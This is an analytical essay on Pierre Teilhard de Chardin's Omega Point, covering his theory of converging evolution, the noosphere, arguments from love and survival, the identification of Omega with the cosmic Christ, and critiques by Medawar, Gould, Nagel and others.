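# Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point

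## Why Teilhard expected humanity to unite

The Omega Point is the end that Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, expected evolution on Earth to reach. He thought that human beings would unite into one thinking whole, and that their minds would meet in a personal centre, which he believed already existed and identified with Christ. He presented the union of humanity as a scientific claim and argued for it from the history of matter and life.

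Teilhard joined the Jesuits at 17, carried stretchers in the First World War and then trained in Paris as a palaeontologist. According to Birx (2015), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, his superiors forbade him to teach or publish his theology and philosophy in the 1920s, after a private essay on original sin fell into Jesuit hands, and sent him back to China. He could still publish geology, and he made his name through the excavation of the Peking Man fossils. He wrote his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), between 1938 and 1940. The Church authorities refused permission to publish it in 1944, and he added a postscript in 1948. It came out in Paris only after his death in New York on Easter Sunday 1955. Despite the ban, the French Jesuits' review, *Études*, printed one of his lectures on the future of humanity in 1946.

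### The law of complexity-consciousness

Teilhard de Chardin states his starting point most plainly in the lecture *Life and the Planets*, where he defines a thing's complexity by how many elements compose it and how tightly they are bound together. He does not count a heap of sand as a true unit, because its many grains have no organisation, and he says the same of a star. Atoms, molecules, cells and animals are true units, and he ranks them by complexity. The 92 chemical elements are at the bottom, followed by molecules, some of them very large (haemoglobin has a molecular weight of 68,000), then viruses with weights in the millions, then cells, then bodies made of cells. Even duckweed, a very simple plant, contains some 4 × 10²⁰ atoms. The ranking also matches the order in which these things appeared, and somewhere above a million atoms, matter begins to behave as if alive.

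Early in *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin argues for a law of complexity-consciousness, which holds that the more complex and organised a thing is, the more conscious it is. He starts from the fact that human beings have an inner life, a "within" as well as a "without". Since nothing in nature appears wholly new, he reasons, some trace of this inner side must exist in everything, even atoms. He adds that whenever we compare two creatures, the one with the more developed consciousness has the richer and better organised body.

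Teilhard uses "consciousness" for every kind of inner life, down to the faintest conceivable perception, and he admits that nobody could detect it in a molecule. He compares consciousness at that level to the change of mass in a slowly moving body, which is real but too small to observe. This comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because physicists have an equation for the change of mass and can measure it at high speeds, while Teilhard has no equation for extrapolating from an animal's mind to an atom's.

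Complexity is also hard to measure in animals, because nobody can usefully count the atoms in a mammal, and the count would matter less than the links between them. Teilhard de Chardin therefore makes what he calls a change of variable. Above the virus, he measures complexity by consciousness, and consciousness by the development of the nervous system. Human beings then rank highest. But the law was supposed to describe a correlation between complexity and consciousness. If one is used to measure the other, the correlation cannot fail, and among animals the law becomes close to a definition.

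### Tangential and radial energy

To explain the rise that the law describes, Teilhard de Chardin supposes that all energy is fundamentally psychic and that in each particle it divides into two components. Tangential energy links the particle to others of the same order of complexity and corresponds to what physicists ordinarily mean by energy. Radial energy draws the particle towards greater complexity and "centricity", the degree to which a thing is organised around its own centre.

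Tangential and radial energy act on each other in a cycle. A particle with some free tangential energy combines with its neighbours. The combination is more complex than its parts, so its radial energy increases. This increase then produces a new arrangement in the tangential field, and the cycle starts again.

Teilhard knew that physical energy could not simply be converted into thought, as one quantity into another. We must eat to think, he says, but the same slice of bread can feed very different thoughts. He concludes that there will never be a "mechanical equivalent" for will or thought, and that a very small amount of work may produce a very great advance if it goes into the right arrangement. He also saw that his scheme implied a growing total of energy, contrary to the law of conservation, and replied that the growth becomes appreciable only in creatures as highly centred as human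 beings. At the end of the chapter he still asks what special energy carries the universe towards complexity, the less probable direction, and he postpones the answer until he introduces the Omega Point. The term "radial energy" therefore names the rise towards complexity without explaining it, and he provides no unit to measure this energy and no test for it.

### Reflection and the noosphere

Teilhard thinks consciousness rose gradually for most of its history and then jumped. He calls the jump reflection, the power of a consciousness to turn in on itself, so that a creature knows that it knows. He compares it to water, which heats steadily and then boils, and to a cone, whose cross-sections shrink steadily to a point. A tiny change in an ape's brain could therefore have had enormous effects. He thinks there was no half-reflective creature in between. His evidence that other animals lack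 reflection is indirect. If they had it, he argues, they would long ago have multiplied their inventions, and we would have noticed. This is a fair reason to think humans are unusual, but weak support for such a sharp line between them and other animals.

Reflection also changes inheritance. Each generation can learn what the previous one discovered, so knowledge accumulates even where brains stay the same. Geologists already described the Earth as a set of layers, from the metallic core through rock, water and air to the biosphere, the layer of living things. Teilhard added the noosphere, a layer of thinking beings and their shared thought. Julian Huxley, the British evolutionary biologist who wrote the introduction to the English translation, liked the word but complained that Teilhard had left it vague. He asked whether it meant the thinking organisms themselves or the systems of thought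 in which they live, and suggested "noosystem" for the latter. The ambiguity matters because it is much easier to establish that people share a body of knowledge than that they share a mind.

### Planetization

Evolution had mostly branched before humans appeared, but Teilhard expected the human branch to converge because the Earth is a closed globe. On a surface without limits, people could always have moved away from one another. He supposed that on an ever-growing Earth life might have stayed single-celled, and that scattered human beings would never have reached even the neolithic stage. On a closed globe, waves of migration eventually meet and turn back on themselves. The population keeps rising while the railway, the car, the aeroplane and radio extend each person's reach, which in effect shrinks the planet. The resulting pressure reinforces itself, because each advance in communication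 brings everyone within range of more people.

He called the result planetization, the drawing together of humanity into one organised whole. He saw it as the latest step in a series in which molecules had grouped into cells, and cells into bodies, up to the human body. He thought people were now grouping together in the same way and would form a single "arch-molecule" as wide as the planet.

Teilhard's essay *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, dated Christmas Day 1945, names three signs that humanity's grouping has mental effects as well as economic ones. Education passes on a collective memory. Rapid communication amounts to a nervous system for the globe. And by pooling their many viewpoints, people gain a common vision of things that none could see alone, such as the world of atoms. Teilhard gave research a special place in this process. In *The Phenomenon of Man* he complains that the whole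 world spends less each year on pure research than on one capital ship, and he looks forward to a time when more money will go to telescopes and atom smashers than to bombs.

Teilhard saw even the Second World War, which had just ended, as evidence of unification. It had scattered armies and refugees across the world and put airfields on the islands of Polynesia. He called the two world wars "two successive turns of the screw" because, in his view, nations that fight to be rid of one another end up more entangled than before.

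Teilhard was right that human beings have remained one species, whereas birds, as Huxley notes, have split into about 8,500, and that migration, trade and the spread of ideas have tied distant societies together. His demographic argument is weaker now, since the United Nations projected in 2024 that world population will peak in the 2080s. Communication can keep increasing contact without population growth, but more contact does not amount to union. Unlike the cells of a body, which mostly share their genes and cannot leave, people have different genomes and often different aims, and living closer together gives them more to quarrel about.

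In *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, Teilhard accepts that outside pressure produces only an "enforced" phase of unification. A "free" phase must follow, in which people come to want the union and mutual sympathy holds them together. He thought he could see this phase starting among scientists, thinkers and airmen who cared more about the future than the present and recognised each other at once across barriers of nation, class and creed. His evidence is that he had experienced such meetings a hundred times, but this shows little more than that he found congenial company.

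### Totalitarian states

Teilhard himself raised the objection that several governments had already organised their populations on a vast scale without producing a higher consciousness. On pages 256 and 257 of Bernard Wall's 1959 translation, he describes millions drilled on parade grounds and standardised in factories, ending in Communism and National Socialism, which he sums up as "the crystal instead of the cell". He replies that an engineer whose machine runs wild redoes his calculations but does not doubt the energy that drives it. He sees totalitarianism as a distortion of "something magnificent", and thinks it leaves out the person. True union, in his view, joins people "centre to centre", by mutual attraction, and makes them more themselves. He also rejected racial doctrines outright, because he thought no one branch of humanity could reach the future over the death of the others.

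Teilhard's position is coherent, and it gives a standard by which a union can fail. But if free co-operation and forced collectivisation both confirm that humanity is converging, the second as the same process in reverse, it is hard to say what political history could count against his forecast. This habit of treating both as confirmation led him into bad judgement. In a lecture in Peking in March 1945, he said it was still too early to tell whether the totalitarian experiments had produced more enslavement or more spiritual energy.

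### How much he thought inevitable

Teilhard's statements on inevitability seem at first to contradict each other. In *A Great Event Foreshadowed*, he says that humanity can no more fail to unite than human intelligence can stop deepening its thought. On page 276 of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he writes that humanity must reach its goal, "not necessarily, doubtless, but infallibly". But in the postscript, on page 307, he denies that the final success of the human venture is "necessary, inevitable and certain".

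Most of the conflict goes away if we separate social unification from final success. According to a footnote to the postscript, nothing could stop the advance to social unification or the development of machinery and automation. But final success depends on chance and freedom, since the higher arrangements come about through lucky combinations and invention, and either may fail. Teilhard de Chardin makes the same distinction in *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, an essay of the late 1940s. He calls unification inevitable, but says that the pressures behind it cannot work well for long without honesty, respect for persons and a belief that the effort is worthwhile, and that humanity could lose its drive even with mountains of coal around it.

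The word "infallibly" may draw on a scholastic distinction, which a Jesuit would have known, between what must happen and what will certainly happen although the agents remain free. Teilhard also gives the word a statistical sense. In the postscript he says that in a very large population the process tends to "infallibilise" itself, because the more people try, the likelier it is that somebody succeeds and the less it matters that some refuse. In a second footnote he adds that for a Christian, God's redeeming power guarantees success, though he places this beyond what the study of phenomena can show.

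The passages can be made consistent, but the statistical argument does not support the claim on page 276. Large numbers protect against failure only when the failures are largely independent, and a comet would strike everyone at once. The more closely humanity unites, the more its members share the same mistakes, so planetization reduces the safety that Teilhard expected from large numbers. Teilhard also insists that thought has arisen on Earth only once and that nothing could replace humanity, so there is only one trial.

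Teilhard's actual reason for confidence, given on page 276, is that if humanity failed, the universe would have aborted its own work, which he had "already decided" was absurd. He reaches that decision on pages 231 to 234, where he argues that creatures who can foresee the future would go on strike rather than keep working for a cause they knew to be doomed. He concludes that either the universe leaves a way open to them or thought is stillborn. He concedes that neither side has tangible evidence, only "rational invitations to an act of faith". He may be right about the psychology, but that would show only that people need to believe in a future in order to build one. People could have that need even in a universe indifferent to them.

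### Does evolution have a direction?

The reasoning above depends on the premise that evolution has had a direction and will continue in it. Peter Medawar, a British immunologist and Nobel laureate, attacked that premise in his 1961 review of *The Phenomenon of Man*, the best-known review the book received. The review opens with several of Teilhard's aphorisms, including the claim that the best guarantee of a thing's happening is that it appears to us "vitally necessary". Medawar called most of the book "nonsense, tricked out with a variety of metaphysical conceits", and wrote that Teilhard had deceived himself before he deceived others. He also objected that he found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main track or privileged axis. He suggested that radial energy, so far as it meant anything, meant something like information content, which engineers can define without mentioning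 consciousness.

The American palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson knew and admired Teilhard, but objected that he had drawn his conclusions from religious convictions he already held rather than from the phenomena. Simpson had also studied the evolution of the horse, a standard example of directed evolution. Earlier accounts had drawn a straight line from a small forest animal to the modern horse, but Simpson showed that there were many branches, most of them extinct. A line appears only if one starts from the modern horse and traces its ancestors back, and much the same can be said of a line that leads to human beings.

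The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. In *Full House* (1996), the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained this without assuming a drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change could spread only towards greater complexity. The most complex organisms therefore became more complex over time, while most organisms remained bacteria. If Gould is right, the past trend gives no reason to expect that the leading species will go on advancing, let alone that its members will merge.

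Teilhard conceded more than his critics acknowledged. In *The Human Rebound of Evolution*, he grants that the neo-Darwinians, who explain evolution by chance variation and natural selection, are probably right about everything below the human level. Evolution becomes purposeful only with human beings, who can invent and plan. But then radial energy explains little in biology, and the direction of the future becomes something people may choose rather than a law they obey. In *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization*, he presents his argument as a series of theorems but admits that none is "rigidly deductive" and that each is an intuition, "a kind of choice". Their appeal is that together they make the world coherent. Coherence is a reason to investigate a hypothesis further, but a false account can also be coherent.

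The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi criticized this looseness in a 1960 review, quoted in Club Troppo's *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023). He said that readers with opposite views could enjoy the book equally, and concluded that it left its problems as unsolved as before.

Huxley, a Darwinian, agreed with Teilhard that mind has risen over a long period, and that the human species now shares its knowledge and could learn to direct its own course. He had reached the idea of human convergence independently, and in his introduction he called Teilhard's speculation visionary but grounded in "a massive array of fact". He also made substantial amendments. He thought complexity was a precondition of mind and not its cause, and that what mattered was whether a living thing could take in information, process it and act on it. He would have preferred to call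 Omega a new state of organisation instead of a final one, and he could not fully follow Teilhard in reconciling the supernatural side of Christianity with evolution.

The best later defence of Teilhard keeps his idea of convergence but explains it by a different mechanism. David Sloan Wilson, an American evolutionary biologist, describes his *This View of Life* (2019) as an updated version of Teilhard's book. Wilson works on multilevel selection, the theory that natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals. When competition between groups outweighs competition within them, their members can become so co-operative that the group itself functions as an organism. Cells did this when they formed bodies, and so did insects when they formed colonies. On this account, Teilhard's series from molecule to cell to society looks much less fanciful and requires no psychic energy.

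But under the same theory, the last step is the hardest. Bodies and colonies evolved because they had rivals, and a united humanity would have none, since there is no population of planets from which selection could favour the better organised. Wilson answers that people would have to do the selecting themselves, by choosing practices for the good of the whole Earth. Teilhard also thought that the last stage would depend on consent. He doubted that people would give it to a mere collective, however well organised, so he looked for a centre that was already a person.

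## What the Omega Point is

Teilhard de Chardin uses "Omega" both for the state humanity would be in once its minds had fully converged and for a centre that exists apart from those minds and causes them to converge. When he introduces the name on page 259 of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he describes a point somewhere ahead where the layers of the world meet, which fits either sense. In a footnote on page 263, he reserves "Omega Point" for the centre, which he calls "necessarily autonomous".

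The state of human convergence and the centre need separate evidence, because either could exist without the other. Faster communication and shared research bear only on the state. Teilhard argues for the centre from what a person is, and from what people can love and are willing to work for.

### Why the centre must be personal

Teilhard thought that educated people of his time had come to regard ultimate reality as impersonal. He blamed the success of scientific analysis, which reduces things to particles, and of astronomy, which had revealed a universe so large that a person seems insignificant. Energy had become "the new god". On that view, personality is a passing property of small things, and the end of evolution, if it has one, would be impersonal, like an ocean.

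His argument for the opposite view, on pages 258 to 260, runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution is an ascent towards consciousness.
2. It should therefore culminate in a supreme consciousness.
3. A supreme consciousness must have, in the highest degree, whatever is the perfection of ours, and that is reflection.
4. To reflect is to be centred on oneself and able to say "I", which is to be a person.
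5. The supreme consciousness is therefore more fully personal than a human being, or "hyper-personal".

Even if evolution is an ascent, it need not have a summit. It could continue without limit, as the whole numbers do, or it could simply stop. If evolution did keep producing more reflective beings, we might expect a great many of them, each more of a person than we are, with no single centre for them all.

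In *The Atomism of Spirit*, Teilhard de Chardin (1941) asks whether united humanity will resemble a colony of organisms or a single animal with one self. He chooses "a single higher soul", mainly because he thinks people could not love a colony. His step from many persons to one centre therefore depends on the argument from love.

Teilhard used "hyper-personal" to describe a focus of personal energies at the heart of the universe. In a footnote on page 267 of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he explains that the universe acquires a face because this focus acts within it, not because humanity or the universe itself turns into a person.

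### Union differentiates

Teilhard de Chardin holds that Omega is a personal centre that unites persons without absorbing them. He argues that evolution has been accumulating consciousness, and that consciousness cannot exist without someone who has it. If Omega gathered the consciousness of the Earth but lost the people who had it, it would lose that consciousness too. Each person must therefore remain self-aware in the final union, and must even become more distinct from the others as they grow closer. He sums this up as "union differentiates", and claims that it holds in every organised whole.

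Teilhard argues against forms of pantheism in which individuals merge into a great All, like a drop lost in the ocean or a grain of salt dissolving in it. He does not count this as union. The drop disappears because the ocean has no organisation in which it could play a part. This distinction is fair, but it narrows his principle that union differentiates its members. Many things that people ordinarily call unions do dissolve their members. If dissolving its members is enough to stop something from counting as an organised whole, the principle is true by definition.

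Teilhard next considers the Marxist hope that we live on in what we leave to humanity, such as discoveries, works of art and a good example. He values these things but calls them "only the shadow of ourselves". We can hand on a coat or a torch, he argues, but we are the flame of the torch, which nobody can give away and still be there. He is right that a universe that preserved only works would not preserve persons, but his argument leaves open whether the universe preserves either.

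The cells of a body do become more different from one another when they unite. A nerve cell and a liver cell have less in common than two free-living amoebae of the same species. But the cells in a body also become less independent. Human red blood cells lose their nuclei, and many cells destroy themselves when the body signals that it no longer needs them. The cells specialize in function, as does a factory worker who performs one operation all day. Teilhard needs the parts to become more fully themselves, which the biology does not show.

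Lovers and teams are much better evidence that people become more themselves through union with others. Teilhard suggests that lovers possess themselves most completely when they say they are lost in each other, and most people have known a friendship or a good working group that brought out abilities they did not know they had. He distinguishes individuality, which we increase by cutting ourselves off, from personality, which we can find only with others. In his view, egoists are right to want to become unique but mistaken in trying to do so by separating themselves from others.

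However, couples and teams are small, their members have usually chosen one another, and they can leave. They also have separate bodies, which keep them distinct however close they become. In the last stage of Teilhard's scheme the bodies are gone, and to explain how people stay distinct without them, he only asserts that centres of consciousness cannot mix. He writes on page 259 that Omega "fuses and consumes" the layers of the world, but his considered view is the one on page 262, where Omega unites centres without merging them.

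### The four attributes

On page 271 Teilhard de Chardin lists four attributes of Omega. Autonomy means Omega does not consist of the minds it unites or depend on them. Actuality means it exists now. Irreversibility means neither Omega nor anything it has gathered can be lost. Transcendence, which he says follows from the other three, means Omega stands outside the time and space in which evolution takes place.

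The four attributes neither include personality nor imply it. A Platonist would say that the number seven is independent of us, exists now, cannot perish and is outside space and time, but it is not a person and cannot love. Teilhard has to show separately that Omega is a person, as he tries to do in the argument above.

Teilhard reaches the list by removing two restrictions on the "Soul of souls" that might develop at the summit of evolution. Because of love, he rejects the idea that it lies in the remote future, which people would naturally suppose since it could form only when everything else was in place. Because of survival, he also rejects the idea that it would be fragile, even though it would seem to depend on matter that eventually runs down.

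### The argument from love

Teilhard thought that most attempts to unite people had failed because they relied on something superficial, such as a material interest to defend or an industry to build. He believed that only love can unite people without diminishing them, because only love joins them by what is deepest in them. He defined love broadly, as "the affinity of being with being", and thought that it was present in some faint form even in molecules and that gravity was its shadow.

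Teilhard believes that nature, beauty and music give us a longing for unity with everything, which he takes to be the beginning of a universal love. This is his reply to the objection that we can love only a few people, and that somebody who claims to love everyone loves no one. But he agrees that nobody can love a collective as such. Society, he writes, has "no thinking mind, no heart, no face". He argues that people could love one another on a world scale only through a personal centre common to them all.

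Omega would also have to exist already. Teilhard argues that love weakens with distance in space, and much more with distance in time, and that it is impossible without co-existence. An ideal or potential centre would therefore not be enough: "To be supremely attractive, Omega must be supremely present."

This last step is too strong. People still love the dead, and couples save money for children they have not yet conceived. But it is hard to feel much for someone who may live a million years from now, and Teilhard is right that a distant ideal rarely keeps a crowd united for long.

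If Teilhard is right about love, humanity will not unite freely unless it has a living person to unite around. That does not show that such a person exists, because humanity may never unite. Belief in such a person might also be enough. On pages 267 and 268, Teilhard says that for human minds to come together, people must "recognise and accept" the centre as a present reality, which they could do even if they were mistaken. He comes close to granting that belief is enough on page 295, where he says that Christian love plainly exists and has great effects, "whether it be founded on an illusion or not".

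His best answer is that Omega was at work long before anybody could believe in it. On page 271 he uses Omega to explain why things have moved persistently towards greater consciousness, a question he had left open when he introduced radial energy. An illusion could not have drawn molecules into cells. But this answer replaces his argument from love with the argument that evolution needs something to pull it. He later conceded that chance and natural selection probably explain evolution below the human level. On pages 291 and 292 he writes that in those lower stages Omega could act only impersonally, "under the veil of biology". Its influence would then look exactly like ordinary biology, so no observation could detect it.

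### The argument from survival

Teilhard observes that human beings, knowing they will die, try to escape death by attaching themselves to something larger and longer-lasting, such as civilisation or humanity. This only postpones the problem, because whatever depends on the Earth will vanish with it. He holds that people would not go on working for a doomed cause, so the centre towards which they work must be "independent of the collapse of the forces with which evolution is woven".

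In 1941, Teilhard de Chardin refines his argument by admitting that one person's horror of annihilation is doubtful evidence, because it comes from such delicate introspection. He thinks the death of all humanity is different, because it would cancel everything that anyone had ever done. Contact with minds on other planets would, he says, only postpone the end. He argues that even a death billions of years away must be ruled out if people are to act with full awareness of what they are doing. In *From the Pre-Human to the Ultra-Human* (1950), he adds that humanity could fall "out of love with its own destiny", and names Sartre's existentialism as an early symptom.

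Part of this psychology is plausible. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He argues that many activities, such as cancer research, would then seem pointless, which shows that we care about humanity's survival in ways we had not noticed. Teilhard was right that a collective death can disturb us more than our own. But a disaster thirty days after our deaths is very different from one in a thousand million years. Physicists have predicted since the nineteenth century that the Sun will burn out, and hardly anyone has stopped working because of it.

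It is also unclear why permanence should give effort its value. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out in *The Absurd* (1971) that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that happens in a million years matters now. A surgeon who relieves a patient's pain has done something worthwhile even if they both die and the planet eventually disappears.

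Critics usually underrate Teilhard's answer to the charge that a need proves nothing. He treats the need as a fact that evolution produced like any other, and that a theory of the world therefore has to explain. On page 290 he says that a mark on a photographic film was enough to make physicists accept fantastic powers in the atom, and that the existence of persons should make us revise our picture of the universe just as drastically. On page 233 he argues that the universe has already overcome so many improbabilities to produce us that we run no risk in trusting it to finish.

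This reasoning might be modeled on hunger, which is some evidence that food exists. But hunger evolved because animals that found food left more descendants, and none of our ancestors gained anything by finding permanence. A creature that instinctively avoids death and becomes intelligent enough to foresee it would dread extinction whether or not anything permanent exists. The good record is also weak evidence, since there would be observers only on a planet where things had gone well.

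So the argument from survival gives a reason to hope that Omega exists, and perhaps to act on that hope. Teilhard sometimes claimed no more. He calls Omega a "postulate" on page 291, and on page 284 he says that science cannot demonstrate that the universe has a direction. In *The Stuff of the Universe*, a late essay, Teilhard de Chardin (1953) still insists that nobody could act fully in a universe that ends in death or is impersonal. But there the convergence of humanity suggests to him "the wild idea and the wild hope" that an ultimate centre may really exist.

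### How Omega can have emerged already

In Teilhard de Chardin's account of evolution, nearly everything new appears after elements group together, and it depends on that grouping as the apex of a pyramid depends on its base. He says that we discover Omega in the same way, as the last term of the series. But if Omega were only that, it would cease to exist when the grouping broke up, which would defeat the argument from survival, and it would appear too late for the argument from love. He therefore adds, on pages 270 and 271, that being the last term is only half of what Omega is. It is also "outside all series" and "has already emerged".

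Taken literally, this makes Omega both a product of evolution and a cause of it. The contradiction mostly disappears if we distinguish the state, which emerges, from the centre, which was there all along. Teilhard de Chardin comes close to making this distinction when he contrasts the centres that evolution produces with "a centre of the second species", which moves the others and does not itself need moving. On page 287 of *The Phenomenon of Man*, he also has humanity finally shift its own centre on to the transcendent one, which requires that there were two to begin with. "Already emerged" is an awkward description of something that never emerged, and the 1948 postscript uses the clearer phrase "pre-existing and transcendent".

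Teilhard also calls Omega the "Prime Mover ahead", recalling Aristotle's prime mover, which causes motion by being loved, without doing anything to what it moves. This gives some idea of how a goal could act on things that have not yet reached it. But Aristotle's mover thinks only of itself, while Omega has to be "loving and lovable". It also remains unclear how something outside space and time could attract a molecule, or a person who has never heard of it.

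### The last stage

In 1950 Teilhard estimated that the end was hundreds of thousands of years away, and probably millions, though he thought the acceleration of human development might bring it considerably closer. He briefly considered whether people might reach other inhabited planets, or whether two noospheres might make psychic contact across space. He set these possibilities aside because he thought human bodies were suited only to the Earth, and two thinking species were unlikely to reach comparable stages at the same time.

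Teilhard de Chardin rejects the idea that the species must grow old and die as its members do, because he sees no sign in so large a living mass of the wear that ages a body. He expects instead a second threshold of reflection, a "critical point of collective reflection" at which humanity as a whole would reflect upon itself at a single point. If he had to bet, he says, he would bet on an explosion of thought rather than a gradual darkening.

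At that point consciousness would leave its material base. Teilhard argued in 1941 that the physical complexity of living matter probably has an upper limit, while thought has none, since every act of reflection makes a further one possible, so the two must eventually separate. He believed that something like this already happens whenever a person dies. An animal's radial energy sinks back into matter at death, he wrote in *The Phenomenon of Man* (p. 272), whereas a human being's escapes and turns towards Omega. The dead can therefore still join the final union, though they reach it fully only when the whole noosphere does.

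This detachment is hard to reconcile with his own law. He defines consciousness as "the specific effect of organised complexity", and an effect should not outlast its cause. He replies that once a centre has become reflective, Omega can act on it directly, without going through the structure that produced it. The detachment is then possible only if Omega exists, so it cannot also be evidence for Omega. He also had trouble with the physics, because in his account part of the cosmos escapes entropy, the tendency of energy to disperse until it can do no more work. Morowitz, Schmitz-Moormann and Salmon write in *Teilhard's Two Energies* that the conflict between entropy and evolution occupied him throughout his scientific career, and that his solution never truly satisfied him.

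On pages 288 and 289 he describes two ways the end might come. In the first, science has conquered hunger and disease, hatred has faded under the influence of Omega, and the final convergence takes place in peace. He warns that this would not be an earthly paradise, because humanity close to its critical point would be under extreme tension. He says this version fits his theory best and that people should work towards it.

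In the second scenario, evil grows alongside good and reaches its own peak. The forces that unite humanity also increase its powers, and people may use them to worship themselves collectively instead of something greater. The noosphere would then split for the last time, into those who accept Omega and those who refuse it, "each attracted to an opposite pole of adoration". Only those who accept it would cross the threshold as the exhausted planet died. Teilhard does not describe what would become of the rest.

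If the split occurred, the Omega Point would still exist, but humanity as a whole would never converge on it. In 1940 Teilhard left open whether the split would happen, and noted that it agrees better with traditional Christian accounts of the last days. By 1953 he was leaning against a split, and expected the parousia, the return of Christ at the end of time, to be "more akin to a maturing than to a destruction".

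## The Omega Point and the cosmic Christ

Teilhard identified the Omega Point with the cosmic Christ, meaning Christ as the one in whom the whole universe holds together and will be completed. This belief goes back to the first Christians, and Teilhard drew it from a few New Testament passages.

### The biblical sources

The letter to the Colossians (1:15–20) says that Christ exists before everything else, that all things were created through him and for him, and that they hold together in him. Ephesians (1:10) describes God's plan to gather up everything in heaven and on earth in Christ when the time is right. John's gospel opens with the Word, through whom God made everything and who became a human being. In 1 Corinthians 15, Paul writes that at the end Christ will defeat every enemy, death last of all, and hand the kingdom to his Father so that God may be "all in all".

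Teilhard noted three verses from that chapter of 1 Corinthians in his diary on Maundy Thursday 1955, three days before he died. Beside them he wrote the two articles of his creed, that the universe has a centre and that Christ is its centre.

These passages support much of what Teilhard wanted to claim. They give Christ a role in the whole universe as well as in human salvation, and two of them look forward to a final gathering. But none connects that gathering with growing complexity or consciousness. Paul describes a victory over enemies, and the passage in Colossians ends with Christ making peace through his blood on the cross. The closest parallel to Teilhard's gradual development is the image in Ephesians (4:13–16) of a body growing to maturity, but that body is the Church rather than the universe.

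### Christianity as evidence for Omega

In the epilogue to *The Phenomenon of Man* (pp. 291–299), Teilhard de Chardin uses Christianity as evidence for Omega. If Omega lay only in the future, he reasons, we could know of it only from the convergence of human minds. But if it exists now and acts on people as one person acts on another, "some excess of personal, extra-human energy" should be perceptible somewhere. If none is, he admits, his whole construction is "vain ideology". He deserves credit for this admission, because he rarely says what we should observe if he is right.

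Teilhard finds the energy in Christianity, and begins with its creed. Christians believe that God is a person and that he governs the whole universe, and they unite these beliefs in the Incarnation, which Teilhard calls "a prodigious biological operation". In his account, God enters matter, becomes one element of it, and takes over the direction of evolution from inside. Christ then draws the minds of the Earth to himself and, once he has gathered everything, rejoins the divine centre he never left.

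Teilhard next turns to Christian love. Plato, Spinoza and Hegel built systems as grand as Christian doctrine, he observes, but none of them produced a living religion. Christians have loved an invisible God for twenty centuries, and thousands have given up every other ambition to do so. This matters to him because he had argued that people could love one another on a world scale only through a personal centre. He thinks people in one region of the Earth have begun to do so through Christianity.

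Teilhard's last piece of evidence was Christianity's growth. He thought that most ancient religions would never recover from the discovery of an immense, evolving universe, but that Christianity would gain from it, because to him a larger universe meant a greater Christ. He compared Christianity to a phylum, a branch of the tree of life, growing in the direction that evolution should take.

The evidence from growth is weaker now than when Teilhard wrote. The Pew Research Center found that the Christian share of the world's population fell from about 31 to 29 per cent between 2010 and 2020, while the Muslim share rose. If growth were a sign of truth, it would now favour Islam. The creed is evidence only that Christians believe in something like Omega.

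Love is Teilhard de Chardin's best evidence, because it plainly exists and has led people to nurse lepers and forgive murderers. But we would expect the same if people merely believed in a loving God. Other traditions have also taught such love. The Chinese philosopher Mozi taught equal concern for everyone in the fifth century BC, and Buddhists cultivate loving-kindness towards all living things. Teilhard addresses this objection in *The Christic*, an essay of March 1955 published posthumously in *The Heart of Matter*. He names Hindu devotion and the Persian Babis as rivals, and replies that Christian love is the most ardent the world has seen, and that without a real love of God the monasteries would empty overnight. He makes no comparison that would establish the first claim. As for the second, Buddhist monasteries are also full, though their monks do not worship a creator.

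### A model taken from faith

On page 292 Teilhard asks to be heard as a "naturalist", not as a believer. Two pages later he says that Christian doctrine coincides perfectly with the Omega Point. He adds that he would never have ventured to propose the hypothesis if his faith had not given him its "speculative model" and "living reality".

The admission is honest, and it does not refute him. Scientists can take hypotheses from any source, and Kepler's belief that the Sun was an image of God helped him to put it at the centre of planetary motion. But Kepler then tested his orbits against Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which did not depend on his theology. Teilhard modelled Omega on Christ and then offered its resemblance to Christ as "the very cross-check we were waiting for". Because he had built in that resemblance, it is not evidence that either exists. The epilogue does not weaken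 the arguments from love and survival, but it adds very little to them.

It also weakens his claim to write as a naturalist. A naturalist could describe Christianity as a social movement and measure its effects, as parts of the epilogue do, but inferring a "supreme Someone" behind the movement is theology. Gray (1975), in *The Phenomenon of Teilhard*, observes that few commentators accept the preface's description of the book as "purely and simply" a scientific treatise. Gray, a Catholic theologian, reads Teilhard as a religious apologist who started with hope and then looked to evolution for reasons to share it. N. M. Wildiers, who wrote the foreword to *The Heart of Matter*, gives another reason for the book's scientific manner: Teilhard had planned a second part on religion, but his superiors told him to keep to science.

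In a footnote on page 298, Teilhard qualifies the identification of Omega with God, writing that Christianity confirms the presence of something "in line with, but still more elevated than, the Omega point". He does so in deference to the doctrine of the supernatural, which holds that God offers human beings an intimacy they could neither guess at nor claim by nature. Omega is then as much of God as someone could infer from evolution, and we learn more about the same God from revelation. Catholics had long said something similar about Aristotle's prime mover.

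### Christogenesis

By 1955 he had dropped this caution. In *The Christic*, he writes that "the Christ of Revelation is none other than the Omega of Evolution". He argues that each supplies what the other lacks. An Omega inferred from evolution alone "remains by nature conjectural", and we can picture its features only vaguely. Christ gives it a face and a birth at a known time, and evolution gives Christ a physical role. Teilhard says that in a static universe Christ could rule only in the legal sense, as a proclaimed king. In a converging universe, Christ can stand at the point of convergence and act on everything that moves towards it.

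Teilhard calls this process Christogenesis, the growth of the universe into the body of Christ. It continues the earlier formation of matter, then life, then mind. He extends the Eucharist in the same way, holding that the priest's words over the bread and wine also apply to all the joys and sufferings that the world's convergence produces.

Teilhard even speaks of a third "nature" of Christ, "neither human nor divine, but cosmic". A third nature would be hard to reconcile with the Council of Chalcedon, which defined two in 451. Gray argues that Teilhard had little interest in what Christ is made of and wanted to describe what Christ does. On that reading, the third nature is a role that Colossians already gives Christ.

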